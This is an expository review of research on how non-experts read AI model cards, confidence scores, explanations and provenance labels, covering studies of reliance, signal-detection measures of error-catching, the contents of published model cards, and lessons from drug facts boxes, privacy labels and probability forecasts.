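# What non-experts infer from model cards, confidence scores, explanations and provenance labels on AI systems

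## The artifacts, their readers, and how understanding and trust are measured

Transparency artifacts are documents and displays that give people information about an AI system or its output. Developers publish them alongside their models, software companies build them into products, and online platforms attach them to images and posts. Some run to several pages, and others are a single number or a small icon. They are meant to let people who did not build a system judge what it is good for and when to doubt it.

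Most of those people are non-experts, meaning they have no training in machine learning. The term covers the general public as well as doctors, caseworkers, judges and ministers, who may know their own field well but very little about how a model works. Researchers in human-computer interaction, risk communication and psychology run experiments to find out what these readers conclude from the artifacts and whether the artifacts improve their decisions.

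### Four kinds of artifact

A model card is a short document that reports a model's intended uses, test results and known limits. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* while working at Google. They wanted one or two pages with fixed headings covering who made the model and when, its intended and unsuitable uses, its training and test data, and how well it performs on different groups of people. One of their sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. They based the heading on unsuitable uses partly on warning labels on food and toys, and one of their sample warnings reads "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens". Readers can use that warning only if they know that a token is a word or a piece of a word.

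A confidence score is a number or phrase that indicates how likely a particular output is to be right. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give the example of a hospital tool that highlights suspect regions in CT scans of the head and shows the probability of bleeding. This score applies to the one scan on the screen, whereas a model card covers a model's record over many past cases. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, about 80 in 100 scans scored at 80 percent show bleeding, which nobody can check by looking at a score alone.

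An explanation gives a reason for an output. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed people a photograph of a circuit board under a coloured overlay. Yellow marked the regions that had most influenced a model's judgement that the board was defective, and blue marked those with little influence. The overlay shows an inspector where to look but not what kind of defect is there. Language models produce explanations in prose, either as a justification after the answer or as a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before it. Researchers call any of these explanations faithful to the extent that it reflects what actually produced the output.

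Provenance labels describe where a piece of content came from, but they do not show whether claims about it, such as a photograph's caption, are true. One form is the content credential, a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits that follows the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A newspaper photograph might carry a credential recording which camera took it, when it was taken, and that an editor later cropped it. Another form is the AI label, a plain notice such as "Made with AI" under a video.

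### Who the readers are

Mitchell and colleagues intended model cards for engineers, policymakers, organisations deciding whether to adopt a model, and individuals affected by a model's outputs, who could use the card to understand how the model works or to pursue remedies. The intended audience has since narrowed. Google's *Model Cards* page now calls the cards "technical artifacts designed for developers and other more technical audiences", though it adds that companies, regulators and end users can still learn something from them. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) reports a concern that the cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people a model affects.

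Professionals without machine-learning training are an awkward case because they are experts in their own field but not in the artifact. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) describes engineers handing a model over to road-safety managers, clinicians or energy traders. The engineers supply a ranked list of the variables that most influenced the predictions and believe they have given a transparent rationale. The managers want to know what would happen if they changed one of those variables, which is a causal question that a ranking of statistical influence cannot answer. The account draws on project experience rather than an experiment, but even a careful reader could easily mistake the ranking for an answer to that question.

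Officials encounter these artifacts when deciding whether an agency should buy or approve a system, and when supervising systems already in use. This supervision, called oversight, means checking AI output with the power to correct or stop it. The EU's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems.

These readers differ more in the decisions they make than in their technical knowledge. Someone using a chatbot decides whether to believe an answer. A radiologist decides whether to overrule a flag on one patient's scan, and a purchasing official makes a single choice that will affect thousands of later cases. A good model card could help the purchasing official a lot but would do almost nothing for the radiologist, who already has the system and needs to know about this particular scan.

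### From publication to caught errors

The case for publishing any of these artifacts rests on a chain of premises:

1. People notice the artifact.
2. They understand it.
3. They revise their beliefs towards the truth.
4. They change what they do.
5. They catch more of the AI's errors as a result.

Each premise can fail even if the others hold. The losses also multiply across steps, so if each step worked for 80 percent of the people who reached it, only about a third of readers would reach the end.

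Other researchers have drawn similar sequences. *Explainability as a Requirement for Hardware* (2023) summarises two models from the literature in which explanatory information leads to understanding, and understanding leads to whatever goal the reader has. In this simplified form, the models leave out whether anyone looks at the explanation or acts on it. Gaube and colleagues, who write about oversight, set more conditions. They ask whether the right information is available to the person in charge, and whether that person can detect it and interprets it correctly. They also ask whether the person has the authority and skill to intervene, and whether intervention is feasible in the time available.

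Advocates most easily take for granted that users will notice these artifacts at all. One interviewee in *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) wondered how many users would read through a standard card on the job. That doubt is reasonable, though it is only one person's and not a measurement. Sometimes there is also little to notice. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 answers from real chatbot conversations. They found that 31.9 percent of the answers appealed to research, reports, experts or some other authority, while 1.33 percent included an explicit web address. Their method over-counts the appeals, since a small audit judged only about two thirds of the flagged cases genuine, and the exported records may lack links that users saw on screen. Even after allowing for the over-counting, they estimate 10 to 20 appeals for every link.

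Readers can pay full attention and still misunderstand, like the managers who mistake a ranking for a list of causes. Even a correct reading can make someone's beliefs less accurate. For example, a reader may understand that a model scored 95 percent on its developer's test, then feel 95 percent sure of its answer to a question quite unlike any in the test.

Changed beliefs may not change behaviour. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets from experiments on AI advice. When the AI correctly contradicted a person's own judgement, people adopted its answer in only 34 percent of cases. Workplace incentives can also keep people from acting on what they believe. Gaube and colleagues point to workplaces that reward rapid acceptance of AI output, which gives a caseworker who suspects an error a reason to let it pass.

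The remaining step, from changed behaviour to caught errors, is the hardest to see without the right measurement. People who receive an explanation may well behave differently, but if they simply accept more of the system's answers, both right and wrong, the explanation hasn't helped them.

### Tested comprehension and the feeling of having understood

*Information That Matters* (2024), a study of people affected by algorithmic decisions, defines understanding as connecting and applying information, and knowledge as only storing it. A comprehension test based on this definition has to require readers to use the artifact, for example to predict an output or judge whether a claim follows.

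Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, built a test of this kind. They recruited 200 people in the United Kingdom, 79 percent of whom reported little or no knowledge of machine learning, and showed each of them four types of explanation for models that estimate the risk of a chronic disease. For each explanation, participants marked two statements as true, false or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge one statement. The other sounded relevant, but the explanation lacked the information needed to judge it, so the only correct answer was "cannot infer".

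The study's bar chart shows how important each of seven biomarkers is to the model overall. Readers can tell from it whether glucose is the most important factor, but not whether raising a person's BMI and insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars don't show the direction of an effect. On the statement that could be judged from the chart, 68 percent of participants answered correctly. They did worse on statements that couldn't be judged from the explanation, whatever its type, and the best result was 39 percent, when guessing among three options would give 33 percent. Part of the gap may come from the test itself, since people who take surveys tend to assume that a question has a definite answer, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

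In the same study, when an explanation settled a question, people who answered correctly rated themselves more confident than those who did not. When it left the question open, people who wrongly read an answer into it were on average more confident than those who recognised the gap, although the difference was statistically clear for only two of the four types of explanation. Readers' confidence is therefore a fair guide to whether they understood what an explanation says, but not to whether they noticed what it leaves out. The framework in *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing* (2023) also measures comprehension separately from confidence in one's own understanding, and adds a third measure, contentment, which is how reliable and informative the reader finds the explanation.

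Many studies measure only whether people feel they understand. Truss and colleagues showed 128 people seven charts and images explaining AI predictions, once without added text and once with text written by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol. With the text, agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and trust in the model's prediction rose by 0.26 points. The study did not test whether participants actually understood more. They spent only about 5 percent longer on pages with the text, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

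The content of the texts also makes the result hard to interpret. In the circuit board text, participants read that such overlays had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 percent in an earlier study. A sentence like that can increase trust without explaining anything about how the model works. Surprisingly for a group meant to represent ordinary users, 59 percent of the sample reported using explanation tools for AI at least weekly. Either the sample was unusual or many participants did not understand the question.

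People's ratings of their own understanding can be too high, or can fail to reflect a real improvement. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, describes research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", people's tendency to believe that they understand complicated things better than they do. When researchers asked participants to apply what they had understood, the participants consistently lowered their ratings of their own understanding. The survey also reports that explanations showing a model's full workings improved people's test performance without significantly changing how well they felt they understood, so researchers using only a questionnaire would have missed the improvement.

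### Trust and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, and researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is what the person does with the system's output, which researchers measure by counting how often the person follows it. Trust and reliance often occur together, but a tired nurse may follow a system she distrusts because checking its output takes ten minutes, and someone who trusts a tool may still verify every line it produces.

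People can overrely on a system by following wrong output, or underrely on it by rejecting correct output. The usual proposed remedy is calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's actual reliability. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) uses the related term "warranted trust", which it takes to include the ability to judge when to rely on outputs and when to reject them.

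The ability to tell a system's correct outputs from its wrong ones is called discrimination, and it differs from calibrated trust. Suppose a clerk knows that a document scanner reads 80 percent of forms correctly. Her trust in the scanner may be perfectly calibrated, yet she may have no idea which forms it misread. If she can't tell and can't redo them all, she will accept every form, including those with errors. So whether a rise in trust is good depends on how accurate the system is, and even perfectly calibrated trust does not guarantee that anyone finds an error.

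Reliance is difficult to observe outside the laboratory. Biswas and Lin studied chatbot users' immediate replies to answers they could have checked. In 28.7 percent of these replies, the user asked for support for the answer or disputed it. The study counted the rest as acceptance, even if the user had checked the answer elsewhere without saying so. A language model labeled the replies, and one human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the labels that marked checking or challenging. The percentage indicates roughly how often people openly question answers, but not whether those answers warranted it.

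### What a typical experiment looks like

To test whether an artifact helps people make correct decisions, researchers use cases whose correct answers they know, such as images of skin lesions with biopsy results or hotel reviews known to be genuine or fake. They pair each case with an AI output and recruit participants, often through online panels such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk. They show the artifact to only some participants and count the correct decisions in each group.

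Studies differ in when they show participants the AI's answer. In some, participants commit to their own answer first, then see the AI's and may revise. Researchers can see directly whether each person changes their answer, but committing first also makes participants think harder about the case than they might at work. In other studies, the AI's answer is on the screen from the start. This is closer to how most people use such tools, but researchers don't know what those participants would have answered alone, so they have to infer the AI's influence by comparing them with a separate group that worked without it.

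Studies with professionals often test the same people more than once, because there are few professionals to recruit. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, 21 endoscopists judged 504 video clips from colonoscopies without diagnostic advice, then judged them again with advice at least two weeks later. In another, 116 clinicians diagnosed a set of skin lesions three times, first alone, then with an AI's diagnosis, and then with the diagnosis and an explanation. Since the explanation always came last, its effect is mixed up with the effect of seeing the same lesion a third time.

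The AI in these experiments often made mistakes. Its accuracy across the ten datasets ranged from 52 to 87 percent and averaged 77 percent. The lowest figure comes from ChatGPT 3.5's fact-checks of news headlines, where "unsure" counted as wrong. Researchers often choose the error rate deliberately. One team picked product reviews on which its AI would be about as accurate as people. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) simulated an AI with GPT-4 outputs prepared in advance and calibrated so that 70 percent were correct.

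Researchers need the system to make errors, because otherwise they could not tell a vigilant participant from one who accepts everything. Benk and Miller gave each participant ten practice puzzles and ten test puzzles, and at 70 percent accuracy each set contained about three wrong outputs. If the system were right 98 percent of the time, a participant would need about fifty puzzles to see one error and 300 to see six. At the pace of that study, 300 puzzles would take each participant close to nine hours.

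Frequent AI errors make these experiments less realistic. Someone who sees a mistake in every third or fourth case has good reason to keep checking, whereas someone whose tool has been right for weeks has less and less. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring, and a half-hour online session contains none. Practice rounds with feedback add to the problem because they let participants learn how often the AI fails, which users of real products seldom know. Laboratory studies therefore probably overestimate how many errors people would catch in systems that rarely fail. But frequent errors could also make participants reject correct outputs that they would accept from a more accurate AI.

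### Measuring whether people can tell right from wrong

Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, distinguishes people who can recognise errors from those who happen to accept or reject at a rate that produces a high score, which counting correct decisions cannot do. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to human oversight, and several recent experiments have followed.

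Two proportions are the starting point. The hit rate H is the share of right outputs that a person accepts. The false-acceptance rate F is the share of wrong outputs that the person accepts. Underreliance is thus 1 − H, and overreliance is F. The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is about 1.28, and z(0.1) is about −1.28. From these come two measures:

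- Sensitivity, d' = z(H) − z(F). It measures discrimination. A person who accepts right and wrong outputs equally often has a d' of zero.
- Response bias, c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2. It measures the general readiness to accept. Negative values mean a lean towards accepting, positive values a lean towards rejecting.

In an invented example, an AI gives 100 answers, 60 of them right. People judge each answer first without an explanation and then with one. A decision is correct when they accept a right answer or reject a wrong one.

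| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 60) | 42 | 54 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 40) | 20 | 32 |
| All answers accepted | 62 | 86 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 62 |
| H | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| F | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| d' | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| c | −0.26 | −1.06 |

With the explanation, people rejected 12 fewer right answers and accepted 12 more wrong ones. A researcher who measured only reliance would report a large success, because acceptance rose from 62 to 86, while one who measured only accuracy would report no effect, because it stayed at 62 percent. If people's job is to catch errors, the important change is the fall in errors caught, from 20 to 8. With only 100 answers, the slight drop in d' is well within chance, but the change in c is not. The explanation made people more willing to accept answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

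The example also shows why the AI's error rate in an experiment matters so much. Suppose people behave as in the table, with the same H and F, but the AI is right on 95 answers out of 100. Correct decisions rise from 69 to about 87. The explanation appears to have added about 18 points, though people are no better at spotting errors than before. Accepting every answer unread would have scored 95. A gain or loss in accuracy at one error rate is therefore a poor guide to the gain or loss at another, and a study that reports H and F separately is more useful than one that reports accuracy alone.

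H and F do not mean the same thing in every study, however. Benk and Miller's 290 participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme, and a "hit" in their study is a theme correctly detected, whatever the AI recommended. Overall accuracy and d' did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present than those without AI, and the shift was largest when an explanation came with the recommendation. Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias. The name is fair because the shift does not show up in accuracy figures, but people without AI had leaned strongly towards saying that no theme was there, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral.

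Berger and colleagues do define H and F by whether the AI was right, but they count only cases where the person initially disagreed with it. In those cases, people adopted on average 34 percent of the right answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. These averages give a d' of about 0.4 and a c of about +0.6, which indicates reluctance to take advice. If we instead count all cases and assume, as the paper does, that nobody abandons an answer the AI shares, the same averages imply that people ended up with the AI's answer about 82 percent of the time when it was right and 55 percent when it was wrong. For the same decisions, c is then roughly −0.5, which indicates a tendency to accept the AI's answer.

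## What readers take from model cards and summary sheets

The "factors" and "quantitative analyses" sections, two of the nine in Mitchell and colleagues' model card, probably matter most to someone deciding whether to use a model. The "factors" section lists whatever might affect the model's performance, such as the skin type of the people in a photograph, the camera or the lighting. The "quantitative analyses" section gives results for each factor and for combinations of factors, so readers can see whether a face detector with a good average does badly on, say, older women with dark skin. The average alone could mislead readers whose cases are very different from the developer's test set. Other headings include the choice of metrics, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

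The proposal included two sample cards but no test with any of its intended readers, technical or non-technical. It also let developers keep the training-data section to a minimum and withhold proprietary methods.

Companies with the most capable models now often publish system cards, which describe a model together with the filters, interface and other software around it. *AI System Disclosures*, from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, explains that a system card can show step by step how a system processes an actual input. Companies use the terms "model card" and "system card" loosely, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out, and many "model cards" discuss the whole system. The documents have also grown longer. Mitchell and colleagues wanted one or two pages, but *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) mentions technical reports for GPT-4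 and Llama 2 that can exceed 50 pages of dense technical language.

### What published cards contain and omit

Most published cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), collected all 461,181 cards on the site in July 2024 and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias or misuse. Only 14 percent had one, down from 17 percent in a 2022 snapshot. In most of these cases the developer had left the site's template text unchanged, so the section described no risks. That left 9,668 cards, about 2 percent of the total, with any risk information.

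This figure makes things look worse than they are for a typical user, because hardly anyone downloads most of these models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, looked at the 500 most-downloaded models on the site in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75 percent of the models had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often consist of general disclaimers, such as that the model may generate harmful content, without describing how the developer tested for this or what went wrong in the tests. That disclaimer is true of nearly every language model, so a hospital administrator learns very little from it.

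A model's popularity and the length of its card are both poor clues to the card's quality. Within the top 500, Chae and colleagues found no meaningful link between a model's downloads and the number of safety and governance terms in its card, which depended much more on who developed the model. In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared popular and unpopular models in a set of 66,909 and found that the popular ones had longer cards with more code examples. The two results are consistent if the extra length mostly helps programmers get the model running. Non-experts may therefore mistake a long, professional-looking card for a sign of thorough safety testing when the extra text is installation instructions.

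Model cards cover technical details more often than risks and limits. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, graded 100 Hugging Face cards and found that over 90 percent covered the model's architecture, its test metrics and the computing power it needs. Roughly 65 percent mentioned safety evaluation and 60 percent mentioned unsuitable uses, often only in passing. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, read ten cards closely, including five that earlier studies had singled out as good examples. All ten described the data and test results, and six assessed the risks of using the model. None explained which factors affect the model's accuracy, although Mitchell and colleagues had given factors their own heading.

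Inconsistent section names also make cards harder to compare. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names across the documentation they analysed, including 97 for information about how to use the model. A purchasing official comparing three models may have to look for the same warning under three different headings, and if she finds it in only two cards, she can't be sure it is missing from the third.

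Leading developers publish far more. In late 2025 Mamirov and colleagues found that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 covered testing by several outside organisations, and that Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 described the behaviour of the whole system in great detail. They used three language models to score how complete the public documents were, and several leading companies got about 80 percent. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) used a different checklist and gave companies an average of 40.69 out of 100, with IBM highest at 95. Both scores measure how much a company has disclosed, so a company could earn full marks by describing a dangerous model in detail. Readers could easily mistake the scores for safety ratings.

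Readers cannot infer a limit that a model card leaves out, and even those who notice the omission will find it hard to interpret. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examines the public documentation for 14 widely used image and video generators. Among those with cards, only the ones for OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. Several popular systems, including Midjourney and Grok Imagine, had no public card. The paper warns against concluding that these companies lack safeguards. That is fair, but the reader still cannot tell whether the developer never tested for the problem, tested and found nothing, or found something and did not publish it.

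Model cards sometimes give a vague warning instead of a known fact. In *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, Brooks, Huang and Mace describe a model trained on LAION, a huge collection of images and captions from the web. Researchers reported in 2023 that LAION contained child sexual abuse material. The model's card did not mention this, and warned only that the collection was "uncurated" and might lead to disturbing content. Hugging Face recorded over a million downloads of the model in September 2024. Most people would take "uncurated" to mean untidy or perhaps offensive, and would have no reason to suspect illegal material.

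Even a completed risk section can mislead readers. Developers mostly write about technical problems such as bias and model limitations, while the largest share of the real incidents in *The AI Model Risk Catalog* involved malicious use and misinformation. The sections still have some use, because bias and other technical failings account for more than half of the recorded harms. But a school that checks a card for risks may think about biased outputs without considering that pupils could use the model to impersonate each other.

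### Studies with readers

Few studies have shown model cards to non-experts, and most of those asked people what they thought of the cards without testing their understanding. For *Interactive Model Cards*, researchers interviewed ten specialists in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics, and then 20 analysts who use models at work without formal training. Participants thought aloud while exploring cards for a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. In the interactive version, they could type their own sentences and see how the model performed on particular groups of examples. The researchers sorted the remarks into themes. They did not count correct answers or check whether participants' trust matched the model's reliability, so the study is evidence about usability and where readers get stuck.

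Its specialists doubted that simpler wording would be enough. One thought that even a well-formatted card with definitions would not be very useful unless it also explained why the information mattered. Another observed that people without training "don't necessarily know what they're looking out for". Trying out the model might help, because an analyst who types in a sarcastic customer review can see the model get it wrong. It could also mislead, because a few correct answers on invented sentences are weak evidence that the model will work on thousands of real ones.

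Hugging Face's *User Studies* showed an interactive card from one of the same researchers to eight people, among them a lawyer, an executive assistant and two engineers. A few really liked it, but most found it overwhelming. The respondents also ranked the sections they would look at first. Their rankings closely followed the order in which the survey had listed the sections, so the second place given to "Bias, Risks and Limitations" is weak evidence of interest in it. With eight people of such different backgrounds, the study can suggest problems but not show how common they are.

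Bracamonte and colleagues (2023) tested shorter and longer model cards on non-experts. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) summarises the results: people considered the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version slightly lowered how trustworthy the AI seemed. These are perceptions, so they do not show which readers understood more or whose trust was better placed. If length alone makes a system seem more trustworthy, even slightly, a very long system card might reassure people who have understood almost none of it.

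Bogucka and colleagues designed and tested a card that summarises a single use of an AI system. It lists the system's purpose, its risk level under the EU's AI Act, its benefits and risks, measures to reduce the risks, and contact details for reporting problems. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to reflect the US population. Each participant got either the card or a much longer report on the likely impact of a proposed system, then wrote an email arguing for or against it. In all three groups, people with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. Each group also preferred the card, the public most of all.

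This is one of the few improvements in task quality that anyone has demonstrated with lay readers. The faster times are unsurprising because the card is much shorter. The better emails are more interesting, since people with less information might have been expected to argue worse. But a well-argued email can support a bad system, and the study had no independent standard for whether the proposed system should go ahead, so it could not test whether the card helped people oppose the systems that deserved it.

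A similar difficulty affects *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which presents software that drafts a risk report for a model from other models' cards and records of past AI incidents. In the study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for a media-industry task, using either this report or an ordinary card. With the report, all three groups were more cautious and gave better arguments for their choice, and they preferred it to the card.

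Any document that lists more risks would be expected to make readers more cautious, whether or not the risks are real. In signal detection terms, the added caution could be a shift in response bias, meaning that readers became warier of every model without getting better at telling suitable models from unsuitable ones. To distinguish a shift in bias from better judgment, the researchers would have needed a pair of models, one of them known to be the wrong choice. The comparison also changed two things at once, because the new report had both a clearer layout and more information about risks than the existing card.

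The one relevant experiment outside the laboratory measured downloads. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) reports that researchers wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and that the additions were moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. A detailed card may well bring a model more users, but the researchers didn't check whether the model suited them.

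None of these studies tested whether readers' trust in a system is calibrated to its quality. A fairly simple test would be to give people cards with the same layout for several systems of known, differing quality, and see whether they trust the better systems more. So far, the studies show that people like short, tidy cards, but not that these cards help them decide how much to trust a system.

### Lessons from drug facts boxes and privacy labels

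Other fields have tested summary sheets more thoroughly. *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch, 2009) reports two randomised trials with American adults. A drug facts box is a one-page table showing how often good and bad outcomes occurred among people who did and did not take a drug. In one trial, participants saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, one of them clearly more effective. One group's advertisements came with the usual small-print summary, and the other group's came with facts boxes. When asked which drug they would take if both were free, 68 percent of the group with facts boxes chose the more effective one, compared with 31 percent of the other group.

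The second trial covered drugs that prevent heart disease and strokes. With the box, 72 percent of people could correctly say how much a statin reduced the risk, compared with 9 percent without it. Most people without the box overestimated the benefit, often by a factor of ten or more. Unlike the model-card studies, both trials used questions that had correct answers.

The box probably worked for several reasons. Its designers knew what decision the reader faced and picked outcomes that matter to patients, such as heart attacks and side effects. They showed the figures for people with and without the drug side by side, so readers could see the difference it made. The numbers came from clinical trials. Participants also had the box in front of them and a reason to look at it, which is easier to arrange in a study than in a pharmacy.

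It is hard to choose which outcomes a model card should report, because the developer of a general-purpose language model does not know whether the reader wants to summarise court files or write advertisements. Benchmark scores show how the model did on a test, not what happens when a benefits office adopts it. A card in the style of a facts box might report how many applications in 1,000 are wrongly rejected by caseworkers working alone and by caseworkers using the tool, but someone would first have to run that trial. Bogucka and colleagues' card is closer to a facts box than a standard model card is, because it describes one use of one system, which may be part of why it did well.

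Research on privacy labels has produced more mixed results. For *Standardizing Privacy Notices*, Kelley, Cesca and colleagues (2010) asked 764 people questions about privacy policies in different formats. People found answers faster and more accurately in standardised tables modelled on nutrition labels than in ordinary legal text. Ten years later, Apple began showing privacy labels in its app store. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users for *How Usable Are iOS App Privacy Labels?* and found people confused by the structure and unfamiliar terms, and frustrated that the labels weren't connected to the settings they could have used to act on the information. *Simplification of Privacy Disclosures* (Ben-Shahar and Chilton, 2016) found that simplified notices had little or no effect on what people understood or what personal information they were willing to share.

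The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Kelley and colleagues gave people a question to answer from the label, and a good table helps a lot when someone is looking for specific information. People installing an app or signing up for a service usually aren't. Neither are most people who start using a chatbot, so even an excellent model card would probably do little for them.

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider make the most sweeping criticism in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book. They argue that lawmakers keep requiring disclosures because these cost the government almost nothing and offend few people, so the public receives far more of them than anyone could read. People skip most, and often lack the background knowledge to use the ones they do read. Ben-Shahar and Schneider think shortening a disclosure seldom helps, because a complicated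 decision depends on a lot of information and a shorter text leaves out things that matter. They say people want advice from someone who understands the subject.

In the facts-box trials, ordinary people made better choices with a one-page table, which is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. The trials don't resolve the complaint about quantity, because each participant saw boxes for only two drugs and had nothing else competing for their attention. Disclosure can also work when nobody reads it. A company that must publish its test results for older patients may fix a problem before publishing them, and Winecoff and Bogen found that supporters of AI documentation emphasise this kind of effect. But they reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies and found only limited evidence that documentation improves how organisations govern AI.

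### Journalists, auditors, procurement staff and advisers

Defenders of model cards can accept much of this criticism and reply that the general public was never going to read them. Hardly anyone reads a company's accounts, yet shareholders benefit because analysts and lenders do. Similarly, one reporter who finds an alarming test result deep in a system card can inform millions of people, and one procurement officer can keep an unsuitable system out of a hundred offices. If model cards need only a few careful readers, their length is much less of a problem, since an auditor would rather have 200 pages than two. This argument is also consistent with Ben-Shahar and Schneider's preference for advice over disclosure, because advisers need a source of information.

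This is a good argument, and it means that a long system card should be judged by whether such intermediaries find the important things in it and pass them on correctly. But many intermediaries are non-experts themselves. In *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova studied how people in law and civil society see model cards and similar documents. According to Bogucka and colleagues' summary of the findings, the technical details did not match the decisions these readers had to make, and the documents did not make the practical consequences of AI risks clear enough.

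Policy staff report similar problems. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people, five of them in policy roles, while building a website that gathers test results for thousands of models. All five policy interviewees stressed that people in their field have little time to piece together technical results and need clear takeaways. One said that having everything in one place saved a huge amount of time. In a survey reported in *AI Cards* (2024) about a summary format for the EU's AI Act, participants agreed that the human-readable card would be useful for checking compliance. These are all opinions about what would help, and Reuel and colleagues have yet to carry out systematic usability tests.

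There is very little evidence on how intermediaries read the long system cards of 2025 and 2026. No experiment seems to have given one to journalists, auditors or procurement staff and counted what they missed or misread. The EvalEval Coalition, the group behind the Evaluation Cards website, has written guides for reporters and officials. Its *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* warns that a company's score on a safety benchmark "is a claim, not an audited fact", and its *Evaluation Cards for Journalists* offers help avoiding "common overclaiming traps". The guides show which mistakes the coalition worries about, but they don't measure how often anyone makes them.

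The closest experimental evidence comes from a study of technical practitioners that Winecoff and Bogen review. Those who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those who had none often raised similar concerns once a researcher asked, and both groups struggled to say what should be done. A well-chosen question therefore helped practitioners notice many of the same problems as the documentation did. That may help procurement offices, which can write questions more easily than they can get a developer to rewrite a system card.

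A careful reader also needs something to check the card against. Reuel and colleagues found that 98 percent of the model and benchmark combinations in their collection had results from only one party. About 96 percent of results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In about half of the few cases where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5 percent threshold. Staff inside a company can ask the people who wrote a puzzling document to explain it, and Winecoff and Bogen report that many do so after skimming the text, but a journalist or a city's purchasing department usually can't. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to give instructions to the organisations that deploy them, which should help with some of these questions.

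One response is to write a separate, simpler card for intermediaries. Brooks and colleagues propose this for policymakers and illustrate it by rewriting part of Meta's card for Llama 3.1. In the passages they quote, Meta mentions about 15 trillion tokens of text "from publicly available sources". The researchers rewrite this as data from the internet and add that no humans manually monitored the base model's training, a claim the quoted passages don't support. A legislator who read only the plain version could repeat that claim in a hearing as Meta's statement. Brooks and colleagues did not test the rewrite on policymakers.

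Reuel and colleagues also simplify, but their summary view for non-technical readers shows gaps as well as results. If a developer has not published its test settings, the page displays a sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." An ordinary model card would simply omit this information, and the reader would have to know enough about testing to notice.

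## How lay readers interpret accuracy figures and probabilities

Even a complete model card contains percentages, and readers often have to guess what they are percentages of. Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005), in *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. Participants chose between rain in 30 percent of the region, rain for 30 percent of the time, and rain on 30 percent of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a little rain falls the next day in 3 cases out of 10. About two thirds of participants in New York chose this reading, but only a fifth to a third of those in the European cities did. Most of the others thought it would rain for 30 percent of the time. A few people, answering in their own words, said that 3 in 10 meteorologists expected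 rain.

A percentage's reference class is the set of cases it refers to. The rain forecast leaves it out, so people supply their own. Those who think the percentage refers to time or region believe that rain is certain and only its duration or area is in doubt. People who had lived with such forecasts for more of their lives were only slightly more likely to interpret them as meteorologists do. The practical harm was small, since people with different interpretations would take an umbrella at similar probabilities, between 51 and 56 percent on average.

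Misreading a probability can matter more in medicine. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that Prozac carried a 30 to 50 percent chance of a sexual problem. Many thought this meant they would have problems in 30 to 50 percent of their sexual encounters. When he instead said that three to five of every ten people he prescribed it to had such problems, patients seemed less anxious. This is one doctor's experience and not an experiment, but stating which group a percentage refers to is an easy remedy.

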